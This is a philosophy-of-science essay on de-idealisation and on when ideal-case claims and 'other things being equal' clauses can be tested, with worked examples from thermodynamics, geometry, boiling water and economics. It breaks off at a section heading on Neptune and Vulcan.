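De-idealisation means putting left-out factors back into a model to see whether its result still roughly holds. McMullin and Nowak assumed that scientists can do this. Several philosophers have since doubted that they can, or that they need to. Tarja Knuuttila and Mary Morgan pointed out in 2019 that scientists usually start with a simple model instead of simplifying a full description of the world, so they have no earlier simplifications to reverse. Angela Potochnik argued in 2017 that many idealisations are permanent, and that scientists make little effort to remove them or even to control their influence.

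Chua, by contrast, argues that to draw a conclusion about a real system from an idealised model, one must know what happens to the conclusion when the idealisation is only approximately true. His example is Stephen Hawking's argument that black holes evaporate. Hawking calculated that a black hole gives off radiation, and since energy is conserved, it must lose mass. But the calculation and the conservation law both assume that the black hole does not change, and a black hole that loses mass does change. Hawking replied that a large black hole changes so slowly that a series of unchanging ones is a reasonable approximation.

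Chua objects that nobody has said what "approximation" means here. The conservation law depends on spacetime having a symmetry in time. Mathematicians have ways to find the nearest thing to this symmetry in a spacetime that lacks it, but these methods do not show how near it is to the exact symmetry. In the notation above, there is no agreed d, so there can be no bound. He concludes that arguments of this kind do not yet justify believing that real black holes evaporate, but he leaves open that other arguments may.

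A year later, Luo and Chua defended a more relaxed standard. They agree with the critics that nobody has a complete description of a real system, but they deny that justification requires one. They argue that a model need only be close, in the respects that matter, to a more realistic one, which may itself be idealised. For example, the ideal gas law can be justified by its closeness to the van der Waals equation, which is more realistic but still treats molecules as hard spheres.

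Where no such equation exists, they would also accept agreement between different families of models. Physicists first found singularities, roughly places where spacetime ends, in models of perfectly symmetrical black holes, and for a long time many suspected that they arose only because of the symmetry. Roger Penrose and Stephen Hawking later proved that singularities arise under much more general conditions.

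More controversially, Luo and Chua accept a record of improving agreement with measurement as evidence. A first calculation from Newton's law of gravity gave only about half the observed rate at which the Moon's orbit turns. Alexis Clairaut carried the calculation a stage further, and the gap closed. Their example of failure is Bohr's model, which physicists gave up after some of its discrepancies persisted through every refinement. Luo and Chua treat the gap that remains at each stage as an error bound, which scientists can use to judge when they may use the model.

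This seems right for using a model under familiar conditions, but it is less convincing for a claim about the ideal conditions themselves. By measuring a gap many times, scientists learn about f(d) at the distances they have tried. As the argument about continuous curves showed, these measurements put no limit on f(0) unless scientists also have some reason to think that the behaviour continues in the same way.

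One of Luo and Chua's examples also shows that early agreement between prediction and measurement can be weak evidence. The Ising model represents a material as a grid of tiny magnets that point up or down. In 1964 it gave 5.20 for a number that describes how a gas behaves near its critical point, where gas and liquid become indistinguishable. Older theories gave 3, and experiments gave about 4.2. The Ising model was therefore off by about 1.0 and the older theories by about 1.2, so it was only slightly more accurate. Luo and Chua put more weight on later refinements, which brought prediction and measurement closer together.

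The hardest case for either side may be quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light and charged particles interact. Physicists extract predictions from it by adding up the first few terms of a series that is not known to converge. Luo and Chua think the theory's agreement with measurements justified this practice from early on, and that mathematical methods of the 1970s later explained why it works. Antoniou and Thébault argue that the idealisations remain uncontrolled, and plausibly always will if physicists use only the theory's own resources. If they are right, anyone who requires a theoretical de-idealisation has to call one of the most accurate theories in physics unjustified. That seems a good reason to accept agreement with measurements as a justification for using a model, but to require more for claims about what would happen under ideal conditions.

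### Ideals that set a limit

Some idealised claims are much easier to refute, because the ideal case is a limit that real cases cannot pass. Galileo gives an early example in *Two New Sciences*. He hung a lead bullet from a nail by a thread and let it swing. It rose almost to the height it started from, and he attributed the small shortfall to the air and the thread. When a second nail caught the thread halfway and forced the bullet into a tighter curve, it still rose to the same level. The idealised claim is that without resistance the bullet would rise exactly to its starting height. Resistance can only reduce that height, so a bullet that swung clearly above its starting point without a push would refute the claim, even if nobody knew how much resistance there was.

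The best-known limit of this kind concerns heat engines, which take in heat from something hot, turn part of it into work and release the rest to something cold. Sadi Carnot described an ideal engine in 1824 that runs without friction and infinitely slowly. In modern terms its efficiency, the share of the heat that becomes work, is

1 − T(cold)/T(hot),

with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. Between 600 and 300 kelvin this is 50%. No Carnot engine exists. Norton even argues, in work that Chua draws on, that its process is contradictory if taken literally, because it consists entirely of states in which nothing changes. But it follows from the second law of thermodynamics that no engine working between the same two temperatures can do better, and this applies to every real engine.

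Suppose an engineer built an engine that took in 1,000 joules at 600 kelvin, did 550 joules of work and released 450 joules at 300 kelvin. The hot source would lose 1,000/600 = 1.67 joules per kelvin of entropy, and the cold surroundings would gain only 450/300 = 1.50. Total entropy would fall, which would violate the second law. Physicists would first look for a hidden source of energy or a faulty thermometer. If they found neither, this one real engine would refute the claim. The test doesn't require a value for K, because the limit is the same however far the engine is from the ideal.

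An engine that falls well short of Carnot's limit is not evidence against the limit. Frank Curzon and Boye Ahlborn noted in 1975 that a British power station working between about 565 °C and 25 °C had an efficiency of 36%, where Carnot's formula allows 64%. The claim that engines can get arbitrarily close to the limit is separate, and testing it does require an error bound. If a frictionless engine's working gas stays one kelvin cooler than the source while it takes in heat, and one kelvin warmer than the surroundings while it releases heat, its efficiency between 600 and 300 kelvin should be 1 − 301/599, or about 49.75%. With gaps of ten kelvin it should be about 47.5%, so each extra kelvin lowers the efficiency by roughly a quarter of a percentage point. If engineers built such an engine with one-kelvin gaps and negligible friction, and it never did better than 40%, that would be evidence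 against the claim that engines can approach the limit, but not against the limit itself.

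## When does getting closer to the ideal mislead?

Anyone who tests a claim about ideal conditions under real conditions that get closer and closer to them assumes that behaviour near the ideal is a guide to behaviour at the ideal. An error bound quantifies that assumption but doesn't make it true. Galileo's rolling ball shows how the assumption can fail. Suppose an experimenter releases a solid ball on a flat board tilted at five degrees, then repeats the test with more and more slippery boards. The ball accelerates at 0.61 metres per second squared whether the friction coefficient is 0.5, 0.1 or 0.03. She might well conclude, wrongly, that friction makes no difference and that the ball would accelerate at the same rate on a frictionless board.

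In fact it would accelerate at 0.85. A solid ball rolls without slipping only if the friction coefficient is at least two sevenths of the gradient. For this board, that minimum is 0.025. Below it the ball starts to slip, and at 0.01 it accelerates at 0.76. A slipperier board would have corrected the experimenter's mistake, but in some cases getting closer to the ideal never corrects such a mistake.

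### The ellipsoid and the cylinder

Norton (2012), in *Approximation and Idealization*, gives a geometrical example. Take a ball of radius 1 and stretch it in one direction, so that it becomes a longer and longer ellipsoid whose middle still has radius 1. If a is the distance from the centre to either tip, the volume is 4πa/3. When a is large, the surface area is very nearly π²a. The ratio of surface to volume therefore approaches

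π²a / (4πa/3) = 3π/4 ≈ 2.36.

The equation of the ellipsoid is x²/a² + y² + z² = 1. As a goes to infinity, the first term disappears, leaving y² + z² = 1, the equation of an infinitely long cylinder of radius 1. Each unit of the cylinder's length has a surface area of 2π and a volume of π, so its ratio of surface area to volume is 2. (The cylinder's total area and volume are infinite, so Norton defines its ratio by cutting out a finite piece and letting the piece grow.) The ellipsoids' ratio does not approach 2 as their shape approaches the cylinder.

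A series of longer and longer capsules does give the right answer. A capsule is a cylinder with half a ball at each end, and as it gets longer it too approaches the infinite cylinder.

| Total length | Ratio for the ellipsoid | Ratio for the capsule |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (the original ball) | 3 | 3 |
| 20 | 2.367 | 2.069 |
| 200 | 2.356 | 2.007 |
| 2,000 | 2.356 | 2.001 |

The difference comes from the ends. The capsule's rounded ends take up a smaller and smaller share of its length. The ellipsoid tapers along its whole length, and halfway from the centre to the tip its radius is √(1 − ¼), or about 0.87, however long it is. The cylinder has no taper, because every point where the ellipsoid was noticeably thinner has moved off to infinity.

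Suppose someone tested the claim "the infinite cylinder has a ratio of 2" by measuring ellipsoids, with 1/a as the distance from the ideal. The gap of 0.356 would require an error bound with K of at least 36 at a = 100 and at least 356 at a = 1,000, so no fixed K is large enough. The measurements would be accurate and would converge, but they would lead the investigator to reject a true claim.

Norton uses the example to distinguish approximation from idealisation, which scientists often confuse. An *approximation* is an inexact description of the system under study. An *idealisation* is another system, real or fictitious, some of whose properties describe the first one inexactly. For a body falling through thin air, "its speed is gt" is an approximation, and a body falling in a vacuum is an idealisation. Anyone can turn an idealisation into an approximation by keeping the description and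 dropping the other system, but the reverse step can fail. The figure 2.36 is an excellent approximation of the ratio for long ellipsoids, but the infinite cylinder is a poor idealisation of them because its ratio is about 15% too low.

Sometimes there is no limiting system. A sphere of radius r has a surface-area-to-volume ratio of 3/r, which approaches zero as the sphere grows. But there is no infinite sphere with a ratio of zero, because its surface would consist of points infinitely far from the centre, and space has no such points.

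### Kettles with infinitely many molecules

Physicists face a serious version of this problem when they explain phase transitions, such as the boiling of water or the loss of magnetism in hot iron. The standard theory describes systems with infinitely many molecules or atoms, but a kettle of water contains only a finite number.

Statistical mechanics, which derives the behaviour of heat from the behaviour of particles, gives a state with energy E a probability proportional to e^(−E/kT), where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. The sum of these terms over all states is the partition function Z. Physicists use Z to calculate the free energy, F = −kT ln Z, and use the slopes of F to calculate properties such as density and magnetisation. Thermodynamics defines a phase transition as a point where F has a kink or some other break. But a finite sum of exponentials is smooth, so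 a system with finitely many particles has no such point. By this definition, water boiling in a kettle does not go through a phase transition. Butterfield and Bouatta (2011), in *Emergence and Reduction Combined in Phase Transitions*, recall that at a meeting in 1937 the physicist Hendrik Kramers held a vote on whether infinite systems were needed.

A very simple magnet shows what happens as the number of particles grows. Suppose that N tiny magnets are locked together, so that either all point up or all point down. Let x be the energy of one magnet in an outside magnetic field, divided by kT. With only two states, Z = e^(Nx) + e^(−Nx), and the average direction of the magnets, from −1 for down to +1 for up, is

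m = (e^(Nx) − e^(−Nx)) / (e^(Nx) + e^(−Nx)).

For any finite N, m changes smoothly as the field reverses. It jumps from −1 to +1 at x = 0 only in the infinite limit. With ten magnets, m goes from −0.96 to +0.96 as x goes from −0.2 to +0.2. With 10²³ magnets, about the number of atoms in ten grams of iron, the same change happens between −2 × 10⁻²³ and +2 × 10⁻²³, which no instrument could distinguish from a jump.

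Philosophers disagree about whether the infinite system is only a convenience. Batterman (2004) argues in *Critical Phenomena and Breaking Drops* that physicists cannot do without it. He distinguishes regular limits, where behaviour smoothly approaches what happens at the limit, from singular ones, where behaviour at the limit differs in kind. In his view, the difference between a liquid and its vapour is a real physical discontinuity, like a drop breaking away from a tap, and the mathematical break represents it. He therefore rejects the philosopher Craig Callender's suggestion that physicists who insist on the break take thermodynamics too seriously.

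Batterman can point to a physical reason for wanting infinite systems. Just below the critical temperature, at which a magnet loses its magnetism, the magnetisation is proportional to |t|^β, where t is the fractional distance from that temperature. A simple theory in which each atom responds only to the average of all the others gives β = 1/2, while experiments give about 0.325. The simple theory leaves out fluctuations, in which distant atoms line up with each other. In an infinite magnet, the distance over which atoms line up grows without limit as the temperature approaches the critical value, but in a finite magnet it can't exceed the size of the magnet.

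Butterfield (2011), in *Less is Different*, accepts that physicists take an infinite limit to derive the strict mathematical break, but denies that this makes the infinite system physically real. A weaker but still striking form of the new behaviour appears before the limit. In the simple magnet, this would be the very steep change in m when N is large but finite. Butterfield and Bouatta say that actual phase transitions show this weaker behaviour, and that it is the one that is real.

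Norton adds that infinite systems can behave in ways that no large finite system does. Imagine an endless row of equal masses joined by springs, all at rest. In suitable units, if xₙ is how far mass n has moved and xₙ″ is its acceleration, then

xₙ″ = (xₙ₊₁ − xₙ) − (xₙ − xₙ₋₁), and hence xₙ₊₁ = xₙ″ + 2xₙ − xₙ₋₁.

Someone can therefore invent a motion for two neighbouring masses that starts very gently from rest, and use the second equation to work out how the next mass must move to cause it. Repeating the calculation gives the motion of each mass further along. In a finite row, the last mass has nothing beyond it to push it, so the invented motion is impossible. An infinite row has no last mass, so the whole row can start to move with no cause, and energy appears from nowhere. Physicists can exclude such motions by limiting how far the masses may move, but they know to do this only because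 finite rows conserve energy.

He also argues that the successful calculations of numbers like β never use an infinite system. Their method, the renormalisation group, lumps neighbouring particles into clusters and requires that Z stay the same. If there were infinitely many particles, Z would be zero or infinite and the requirement would constrain nothing. The calculations therefore concern larger and larger finite systems, and the infinite case enters only as the limit of those systems' properties.

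The evidence seems to favour Butterfield and Norton about what happens when water boils in a kettle. Norton quotes the physicist Michael Fisher, who reported that in experiments on small samples the sharp peak at a phase transition becomes rounded, as the finite theory implies. A truly discontinuous transition would be evidence against atoms. Luo and Chua consider Batterman's worry largely answered. Lavis, Kühn and Frigg (2021), in *Becoming large, becoming infinite*, argue that large finite systems represent phase transitions correctly, as singularities that are only beginning to form. Batterman is still right that the infinite limit is very useful, since calculating with 10²³ particles is impractical. But it is useful because large finite systems already come very close to the limiting values, and that has to be checked separately for each property.

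### The boiling point of pure water

In those examples the problem arises at the last step, from very large to infinite, but with boiling water it appears much earlier. Schoolbooks state that pure water boils at 100 °C under standard atmospheric pressure. This is an idealised generalisation, because no water is perfectly pure. Chang (2007), in *The Myth of the Boiling Point*, shows that purer water followed it less closely, although one would expect purer water to follow it more closely.

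Around 1770 the Genevan geologist Jean-André De Luc set out to measure the temperature of what he called true boiling. He suspected that the layer of water touching a hot vessel was hotter than the rest. To bring all the water to the same temperature, he heated it slowly in an oil bath, using a flask with a neck only about a centimetre wide. The water produced occasional large bubbles, some explosive, while its temperature varied from 100 °C to over 103 °C. It later settled into a steadier boil at 101.9 °C.

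De Luc thought dissolved air was making water bubble too early, so he tried to remove it. Chang's companion page *De Luc's work on boiling* describes the procedure. De Luc boiled the water and sealed it in a tube while it was hot. As the water cooled, it shrank and left a vacuum, into which more air escaped. Shaking helped release the air, and in the final experiment he shook the flask for four weeks. The water then reached 112.2 °C at normal pressure before it exploded into steam.

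Other experimenters changed the vessel. In the 1810s Joseph-Louis Gay-Lussac reported that water boiled at 100 °C in metal but at 101.2 °C in glass. In 1842 François Marcet heated water above 105 °C in glass vessels that he had first used to boil strong sulphuric acid. According to *The superheating race*, another of Chang's pages, the Ghent chemist François Donny carefully treated the surface, removed the air, and reached 137 °C. He concluded in 1846 that liquids boil in the ordinary way only when they contain dissolved gas, and so only when they are impure.

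In 1861 Louis Dufour, a physicist in Lausanne, kept water away from the vessel's walls by suspending drops of it in other liquids. He heated the drops to 178 °C without even removing the air. In Chang's own experiments, degassed water reached 108 or 109 °C before it exploded. Avedisian (1985), in *The Homogeneous Nucleation Limits of Liquids*, gives 575.1 kelvin, or about 302 °C, as the highest measured temperature of liquid water at atmospheric pressure.

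Surface tension explains most of this. It squeezes a bubble of radius r with an extra pressure of 2σ/r, where σ is the surface tension, and the steam inside has to resist this as well as the atmosphere. For a bubble a hundredth of a millimetre in radius, the extra pressure is about 0.12 bar, and the water must be at about 103 °C for the steam to resist it. For a bubble a tenth of that size, the water must be at about 120 °C. The formula gives an infinite pressure for a bubble that has to grow from nothing. *Modern theories of boiling* explains that bubbles in an ordinary pan grow instead from small pockets of air or empty space in the rough surface. Chang admits that he doesn't fully understand how dissolved air helps.

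Overheated water is unstable, but nobody could wait long enough to see pure water boil at 101 °C. Avedisian calculates that even at 560 kelvin (287 °C), a bubble would take about 10⁶⁸ years to form by chance in a cubic centimetre of water. At 575 kelvin it would take about three minutes, and at 580 kelvin less than a billionth of a second. If "ideal" means that nothing is present to start a bubble, water does have a fairly definite boiling temperature, but it is close to 300 °C.

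These experiments refuted the claim that pure water, heated at standard pressure, always boils at 100 °C. They were stronger evidence against it than a single counterexample would be, because the discrepancy grew as the experimenters removed impurities. They did not rule out that 100 °C is special, and scientists restated the claim in two ways.

In 1777 a Royal Society committee chaired by Henry Cavendish recommended that instrument makers fix the upper point of a thermometer by putting it in the steam from boiling water rather than in the water. Chang's page *Is the steam point more fixed than the boiling point?* reports that Marcet later confirmed the advantage of this method, finding that the steam was only a few tenths of a degree above 100 °C when the water was above 105 °C. But around 1880 John Aitken found that steam can cool below its normal condensation temperature without condensing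 if the air contains no dust. The steam point, too, may therefore have been steady partly because the air was dusty.

The other restatement, which *19th-century theories of boiling* traces, concerns pressure. At 100 °C, the vapour that forms over water in a closed space has a pressure of one atmosphere. On this view, water at that temperature can boil but need not. Désiré Gernez added that, to boil, the water must also contain a surface where it meets a gas. He lowered a tiny pocket of trapped air into overheated water, and ordinary boiling began. Charles Tomlinson lowered a clean wire cage full of air into an overheated liquid, saw no boiling, and attributed boiling to specks of dust instead. On either account, something other than pure water started the bubbles.

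A chemist could fairly reply to Chang that textbook writers meant the claim about pressure all along. That claim is true, or very nearly true, and can be tested with pure water in contact with its vapour. But nobody can work out from it when a particular flask of water will boil, though many people who learn the schoolbook sentence think they can.

### The theory of the second best

Economists call a market efficient when no change could benefit one person without harming another. They can prove that a market is efficient under certain ideal conditions, such as strong competition among sellers and no harm to outsiders. Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed in "The General Theory of Second Best" (1956) that if one condition cannot be met, meeting more of the others may make the outcome worse. A market that meets more of the conditions is therefore not necessarily closer to being efficient.

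Suppose that a single firm makes a chemical. Each tonne costs the firm £20 to produce and does £30 of damage to a fishery downstream, for which the firm pays nothing. Buyers take Q tonnes when the price is £(100 − Q). The total benefit is what the chemical is worth to buyers, minus the cost of production and the damage:

(100Q − Q²/2) − 20Q − 30Q = 50Q − Q²/2.

This market violates two ideal conditions because the firm has no competitors and doesn't pay for the damage. Competition would drive the price down to the cost of producing each tonne, and a tax of £30 per tonne would make the firm pay for the damage.

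| Market | Price | Tonnes sold | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One firm, no tax | £60 | 40 | £1,200 |
| Competition, no tax | £20 | 80 | £800 |
| One firm, tax | £75 | 25 | £937.50 |
| Competition and tax | £50 | 50 | £1,250 |

The market does best with both reforms, as the theorem requires, but either reform alone leaves people worse off in total than neither. To raise its profit, the lone firm charges too much, which happens to limit pollution. Competition removes the high price that was limiting pollution, while the tax raises a price that was already too high. The chemist who corrected the ideal gas law for the size of molecules but not for their attraction had the same problem.

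Lipsey and Lancaster's general argument uses calculus. Let F measure how well off people are, as a function of the quantities x₁ to xₙ of n goods, and let Φ = 0 express what producers are able to make. Write Fᵢ and Φᵢ for the rates at which F and Φ change with good i. At the ideal outcome Fᵢ/Fₙ = Φᵢ/Φₙ for every good. Now suppose that something holds the first of these conditions at the wrong value, so that F₁/Fₙ = k·Φ₁/Φₙ with k different from 1. The best outcome that is still possible then satisfies

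Fᵢ/Fₙ = (Φᵢ + c·Aᵢ) / (Φₙ + c·Aₙ),

where c is a constant and Aᵢ is the rate at which F₁/Fₙ − k·Φ₁/Φₙ changes with good i. The extra terms can be positive or negative, depending on how the goods affect one another. In general, the original rule is therefore no longer the right one for the other goods.

The theorem doesn't imply that partial reforms usually fail. In the example, competition without the tax would still have been an improvement if the damage had been less than £20 per tonne. Economists therefore need to know how large the remaining imperfection is and how it interacts with the one they want to remove.

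Counting how many conditions a market meets is a poor measure of its distance from the ideal, but the outcome in the example does approach the ideal one when every imperfection becomes small. If the government halved both imperfections together, by limiting the firm's margin to £20 and setting a tax of £15, the price would be £55 and the total benefit £1,237.50. If it removed nine tenths of each, the benefit would be £1,249.50.

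### Checking the approach

A sensible precaution is to take readings at several distances from the ideal and check whether they move steadily towards the claimed value. This would have exposed the schoolbook claim about water, since the readings of 101.9, 112.2 and 137 °C move away from 100. But a steady approach is not enough. The ellipsoids' ratio converges, but to the wrong value for the cylinder, and the rolling ball's acceleration doesn't change until the ball slips. An experimenter can foresee the slipping only by working out how much friction the ball needs to roll.

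She can also approach the ideal by more than one route. If she measured capsules as well as ellipsoids, she would find a ratio of 2 for capsules and 2.36 for ellipsoids, and would know that at least one was not the cylinder's. Agreement between routes is reassuring only if they don't share a fault. Gay-Lussac got water to boil at 100 °C in a metal vessel, and found that adding metal filings to a glass vessel lowered the boiling point towards the same figure. The two methods agreed because both gave bubbles places to form.

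Finally, something that the experimenter has removed may have been producing the effect. The experimenter can check this directly by putting it back, as Gernez did with his pocket of air. The question arises for the puck because Aristotle believed that air keeps a thrown object moving after it leaves the hand. If he were right, a puck in a vacuum would stop almost at once, and its long slides in ordinary air would be no evidence for Galileo's claim. An experimenter can test this by pumping out some of the air. The puck should then stop sooner on Aristotle's view, but it slides further.

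## When does "the conditions were not perfect" become an empty excuse?

When someone blames friction for a puck slowing down, a spring balance can show whether they are right. Claims outside mechanics often include a qualification such as "if nothing interferes" or "other things being equal" (in Latin, *ceteris paribus*). Philosophers call this a *ceteris paribus clause*, and it can be much harder to tell whether someone is using it honestly.

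### False or trivial

The philosopher Marc Lange put the problem as a dilemma in 1993. One of his examples is the law of thermal expansion, according to which a metal bar of length L₀ lengthens by

ΔL = k·L₀·ΔT

when its temperature rises by ΔT, where k depends on the metal. A one-metre steel bar should lengthen by about 1.2 millimetres if someone heats it by 100 °C. But it may not lengthen at all if someone else is hammering on its ends, so the law as it stands is false. A physicist could add "unless someone hammers on it", but a clamp or a rigid casing would also stop the bar from expanding, and the list seems to have no end.

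Suppose she adds "unless something interferes" instead. No bar will now contradict the law. But if "interferes" just means "stops the law from holding", she has claimed only that the bar lengthens by this amount except when it doesn't.

Lange credited the dilemma to a 1988 paper by Hempel. Earman and Roberts (1999), in *Ceteris Paribus, There Is No Problem of Provisos*, argue that Hempel was discussing something else. To predict a planet's path from Newton's laws, an astronomer has to assume that only gravity acts on it. This rules out friction, magnetic forces and, as Hempel added, angelic or diabolic influences. This list looks endless too, but Hempel noticed that a single assumption covers it. If there are two bodies, the astronomer assumes that the total force on each equals the gravitational pull of the other. She needs this assumption to apply Newton's laws to the planet, but its failure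 would not make the laws false, because the second law relates acceleration to the total force, whatever produces it.

### Definite and indefinite clauses

In *Ceteris paribus laws* (2002), the philosopher Gerhard Schurz calls a clause *definite* if it lists the disturbing factors it excludes, as the astronomer's does, and *indefinite* if it excludes whatever might interfere, which nobody can spell out. "Planets move in ellipses if no force acts on them except the Sun's gravity" has a definite clause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011) gives "birds can fly" as an example of a claim with an indefinite clause. Someone could exclude penguins, chicks and birds with clipped wings, but the list would still miss other cases, such as birds covered in oil.

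Earman, Roberts and Smith (2002), in *Ceteris Paribus Lost*, call definite clauses "lazy", because people leave out the list of exceptions only to save themselves trouble. They think Lange's metal bar is an example. His list is endless in everyday language, but a physicist can replace it with the condition that nothing outside the bar exerts stress on its surface.

A claim with a definite clause is falsifiable in principle, even if nobody can test it directly. The planets all pull on each other, so none has ever been subject only to the Sun's gravity. But a report that a planet subject only to the Sun's gravity moved in a square would contradict the claim about planetary orbits.

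"Birds can fly if nothing interferes" is different because nobody has specified what observation would establish that nothing interfered. A bird that can't fly contradicts the claim only if that can be established. In effect, the claim is that for every bird that can't fly, something interferes. This has the same all-and-some form as "every metal has some solvent", which no observation can contradict. Schurz made a related point in *Ceteris Paribus and Ceteris Rectis Laws* (2014), where he distinguished "other things being equal" from "other things being right". A claim of the second kind involves only the existence of suitable conditions, which makes it much harder to confirm or refute.

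Whether a claim's appeal to imperfect conditions is an empty excuse can change as knowledge grows. Earman and colleagues give two reasons why people may be unable to state a clause in full. They may not yet know the conditions, in which case research could make the clause definite, or there may be no finite list of conditions.

Taken literally, "other things being equal" doesn't require a list of those other things. For example, the claim that a driver with more alcohol in the blood is more likely to crash, other things being equal, compares drivers who are otherwise alike. Experimenters can test such comparisons by assigning people to groups at random, which tends to balance all the other factors, including those nobody has thought of. In Kenya, the economists Jessica Cohen and Pascaline Dupas randomly varied what clinics charged pregnant women for mosquito nets. The share of women who took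 a net was about 60 percentage points lower at 60 US cents than when nets were free. If the share had been higher instead, the result would have counted against the law of demand, at least for those women.

### The case against indefinite clauses

Earman and colleagues argue that nobody can test a claim with an indefinite clause. Suppose an observer believes that birds can fly if nothing interferes, and she sees a bird in her garden. She can't deduce that this bird can fly, or even that it probably can, because something may be interfering. To predict anything, she must assume that nothing is interfering. If she can check this, she can write the check into the claim, which then has a definite clause. If she can't, her prediction rests on an assumption that nobody can test, and she can always blame that assumption if the prediction fails.

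They also reject two common ways of supporting such claims. A strong correlation between A and B in some population is evidence for a claim about that correlation, and that claim needs no "if nothing interferes" clause. Explaining every exception is not enough either. Many white substances are safe to eat, and a chemist can explain why each poisonous one is poisonous, but nobody concludes that white substances are safe to eat if nothing interferes.

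Earman and colleagues think scientists can keep using the phrase "other things being equal". When a cancer specialist says that smoking causes cancer, other things being equal, she may be summarising many testable findings, for instance that smokers get lung cancer more often and that compounds in tobacco smoke make normal cells cancerous at a higher rate. On this view, she has tested those findings, and the sentence is a convenient abbreviation for them.

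Lange, however, denies that an open-ended clause has to be empty. In *Who's Afraid of Ceteris-Paribus Laws?* he considers the claim that only aristocrats became officers in the eighteenth-century British navy, unless a man was an aristocrat's protégé, or there was fraud, or he had shown unusual gallantry as a sailor, "or something like that". The list is incomplete, but it gives readers a fair idea of what else would count as an exception. If the navy had routinely commissioned shopkeepers' sons who had no patrons and no special record, the claim would be false.

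Lange gives the example of someone who claims she can run a four-minute mile. After each failure she adds an exception, first for this track and then for sunny Tuesdays in March, until it is clear that she never committed herself to anything. He thinks scientists do better because their training gives them a shared understanding of what counts as interference. Economists, for example, don't bother to exclude comets that wipe out all buyers and sellers, since these are too rare to matter for their purposes.

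Earman and Roberts reply that a whole community could change its shared understanding, without admitting it, whenever results were awkward. An astrologer can also claim that only trained astrologers know when the stars' influence will show. Critics have accused psychoanalysts, and more recently some people who warn about AI, of changing their standards in this way. The danger is real, but it doesn't follow that only a complete list of exceptions can prevent it. A historian could judge whether a sailor's case resembled Lange's exceptions before she learned whether he became an officer. If several historians did so separately and agreed, the clause would not be an empty excuse.

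### Testing without a complete list

Nancy Cartwright, another philosopher of science, replied to Earman and colleagues that scientists test hedged laws just as they test any others, by controlling for interference, including interference that no known theory describes. One of her examples is Gravity Probe B, a satellite that Stanford physicists used to test general relativity's prediction that the Earth very slowly turns the axis of an orbiting gyroscope. The satellite's gyroscopes were extremely round quartz spheres coated with a superconductor, and the designers removed or calculated every other influence on them that they could foresee.

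After the satellite's launch in 2004, its gyroscopes drifted in ways the physicists had not expected. They traced the problem to uneven patches of electric potential on the spheres and their housings, and checked this explanation by pointing the satellite away from its guide star, which made the disturbance larger. Once they had allowed for the patches, both effects they were looking for agreed with the theory, the larger to within about 0.3% and the much smaller one to within about 19%.

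This supports Cartwright's view that scientists don't need a complete list of possible disturbances before they start. But the physicists did need theories that limited what could be on the list. Whatever turns a gyroscope has to exert a torque on it, so they knew how an unknown disturbance would have to act. Earman and colleagues make much the same point, arguing that the experiment relied on well-tested laws about forces and torques. No comparable theory covers everything that can stop a bird from flying.

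Many sciences lack such a theory and use statistics instead. Kowalenko (2011), in *The epistemology of hedged laws*, discusses large studies of diet. They found that women who ate at least five ounces (about 140 grams) of nuts a week had a 34% lower risk of coronary heart disease and a 29% lower risk of type 2 diabetes, while men who did so had a 21% lower risk of prostate cancer. Researchers can't easily control what thousands of people eat for years, so they use a regression model, which in its simplest form is

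Y = b₀ + b₁X₁ + b₂X₂ + … + bₚXₚ + error.

Here Y measures health, X₁ is the quantity of nuts eaten, and the other Xs are factors such as age, weight and smoking. The number b₁ estimates how much Y differs between people who eat different quantities of nuts but are alike in every other X.

Kowalenko argues that the model determines what the clause means. In "nuts lower the risk of heart disease, other things being equal", the other things are the factors the researchers controlled for. Anyone can then test the claim by comparing two new populations that are similar in those factors. If the population that eats more nuts does not have a lower risk of heart disease, that counts against the claim.

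Kowalenko acknowledges in a footnote that Earman and colleagues would accept that a claim with such a precise clause can be tested. His method therefore replaces an indefinite clause with a definite one. It also limits what researchers can do after a failed test. They may add another factor to the model, but he says this changes what the clause means. The old claim has still failed, and the new one needs to be tested on data that did not suggest it.

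He also argues that nobody can justifiably say a clause is impossible to complete even in principle, because nobody knows what scientists with the best possible knowledge could state. That is a good reason to keep looking for the missing conditions, but it doesn't make a claim testable while they are missing.

Glymour, in *A Semantics and Methodology for Ceteris Paribus Hypotheses*, suggests a weaker standard, by which at least some hedged claims can be verified or refuted "in the limit". Roughly, an investigator who keeps collecting data and revising her opinion will eventually settle on the right answer, though she may never know that she has. This standard is better than none, but there is no particular moment at which she must give up the claim.

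### Excuses as cheques

In 1995, Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey proposed judging a hedged law by how its exceptions can be explained. Roughly, they accept "As are Bs, if nothing interferes" if, whenever an A is not a B, some factor explains why and also explains something else. For example, a hammer that stops a bar from expanding also dents it. They compared the "if nothing interferes" clause to a cheque. Whoever uses it promises to explain each exception by such a factor, and the cheque bounces if there isn't one. Nobody has to list the factors in advance, but a factor whose only known effect is to save the law doesn't count.

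The main objection is that the rule lets in absurd laws. Earman and Roberts take "spherical bodies conduct electricity, if nothing interferes" as an example. A glass marble doesn't conduct, but its molecular structure explains why, and also explains how it responds to heat. The same is true of every other sphere that fails to conduct, so the law passes, even though being spherical has nothing to do with conducting electricity. James Woodward found that "charged objects accelerate at n metres per second squared" passes for every value of n, since an electric field can account for any other acceleration. Schurz proved that almost any condition can take the place of "spherical" if an outcome always has causes that someone could identify independently.

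Hüttemann (2014), in *Ceteris Paribus Laws in Physics*, repairs the rule by also requiring evidence of how a system would behave without the disturbing factors. Investigators can get this evidence by varying those factors or calculating their effects. He compares Newton's first law, of which the puck claim is an instance, with an invented rival, "Every body rotates, unless forces compel it to change that state." Defenders of the rival could make the same excuse, because forces act on every real body. But when an experimenter weakens the magnetic field around a charged particle, its motion gets closer to a straight line at constant speed, and it does not start to rotate. Woodward's example fails in the same way for every n except zero.

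The extra requirement also explains what is wrong with the conducting spheres. An experimenter can't weaken the molecular structure of a glass marble to see whether it starts to conduct, and if she used copper instead, she would find that cubes conduct as well as spheres. Hüttemann's test assumes that behaviour near the ideal is a guide to behaviour at the ideal, so it can mislead in the ways that the ellipsoids and the boiling water did. Even so, it is much stricter than asking only for an explanation of each exception.

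### Neptune and Vulcan

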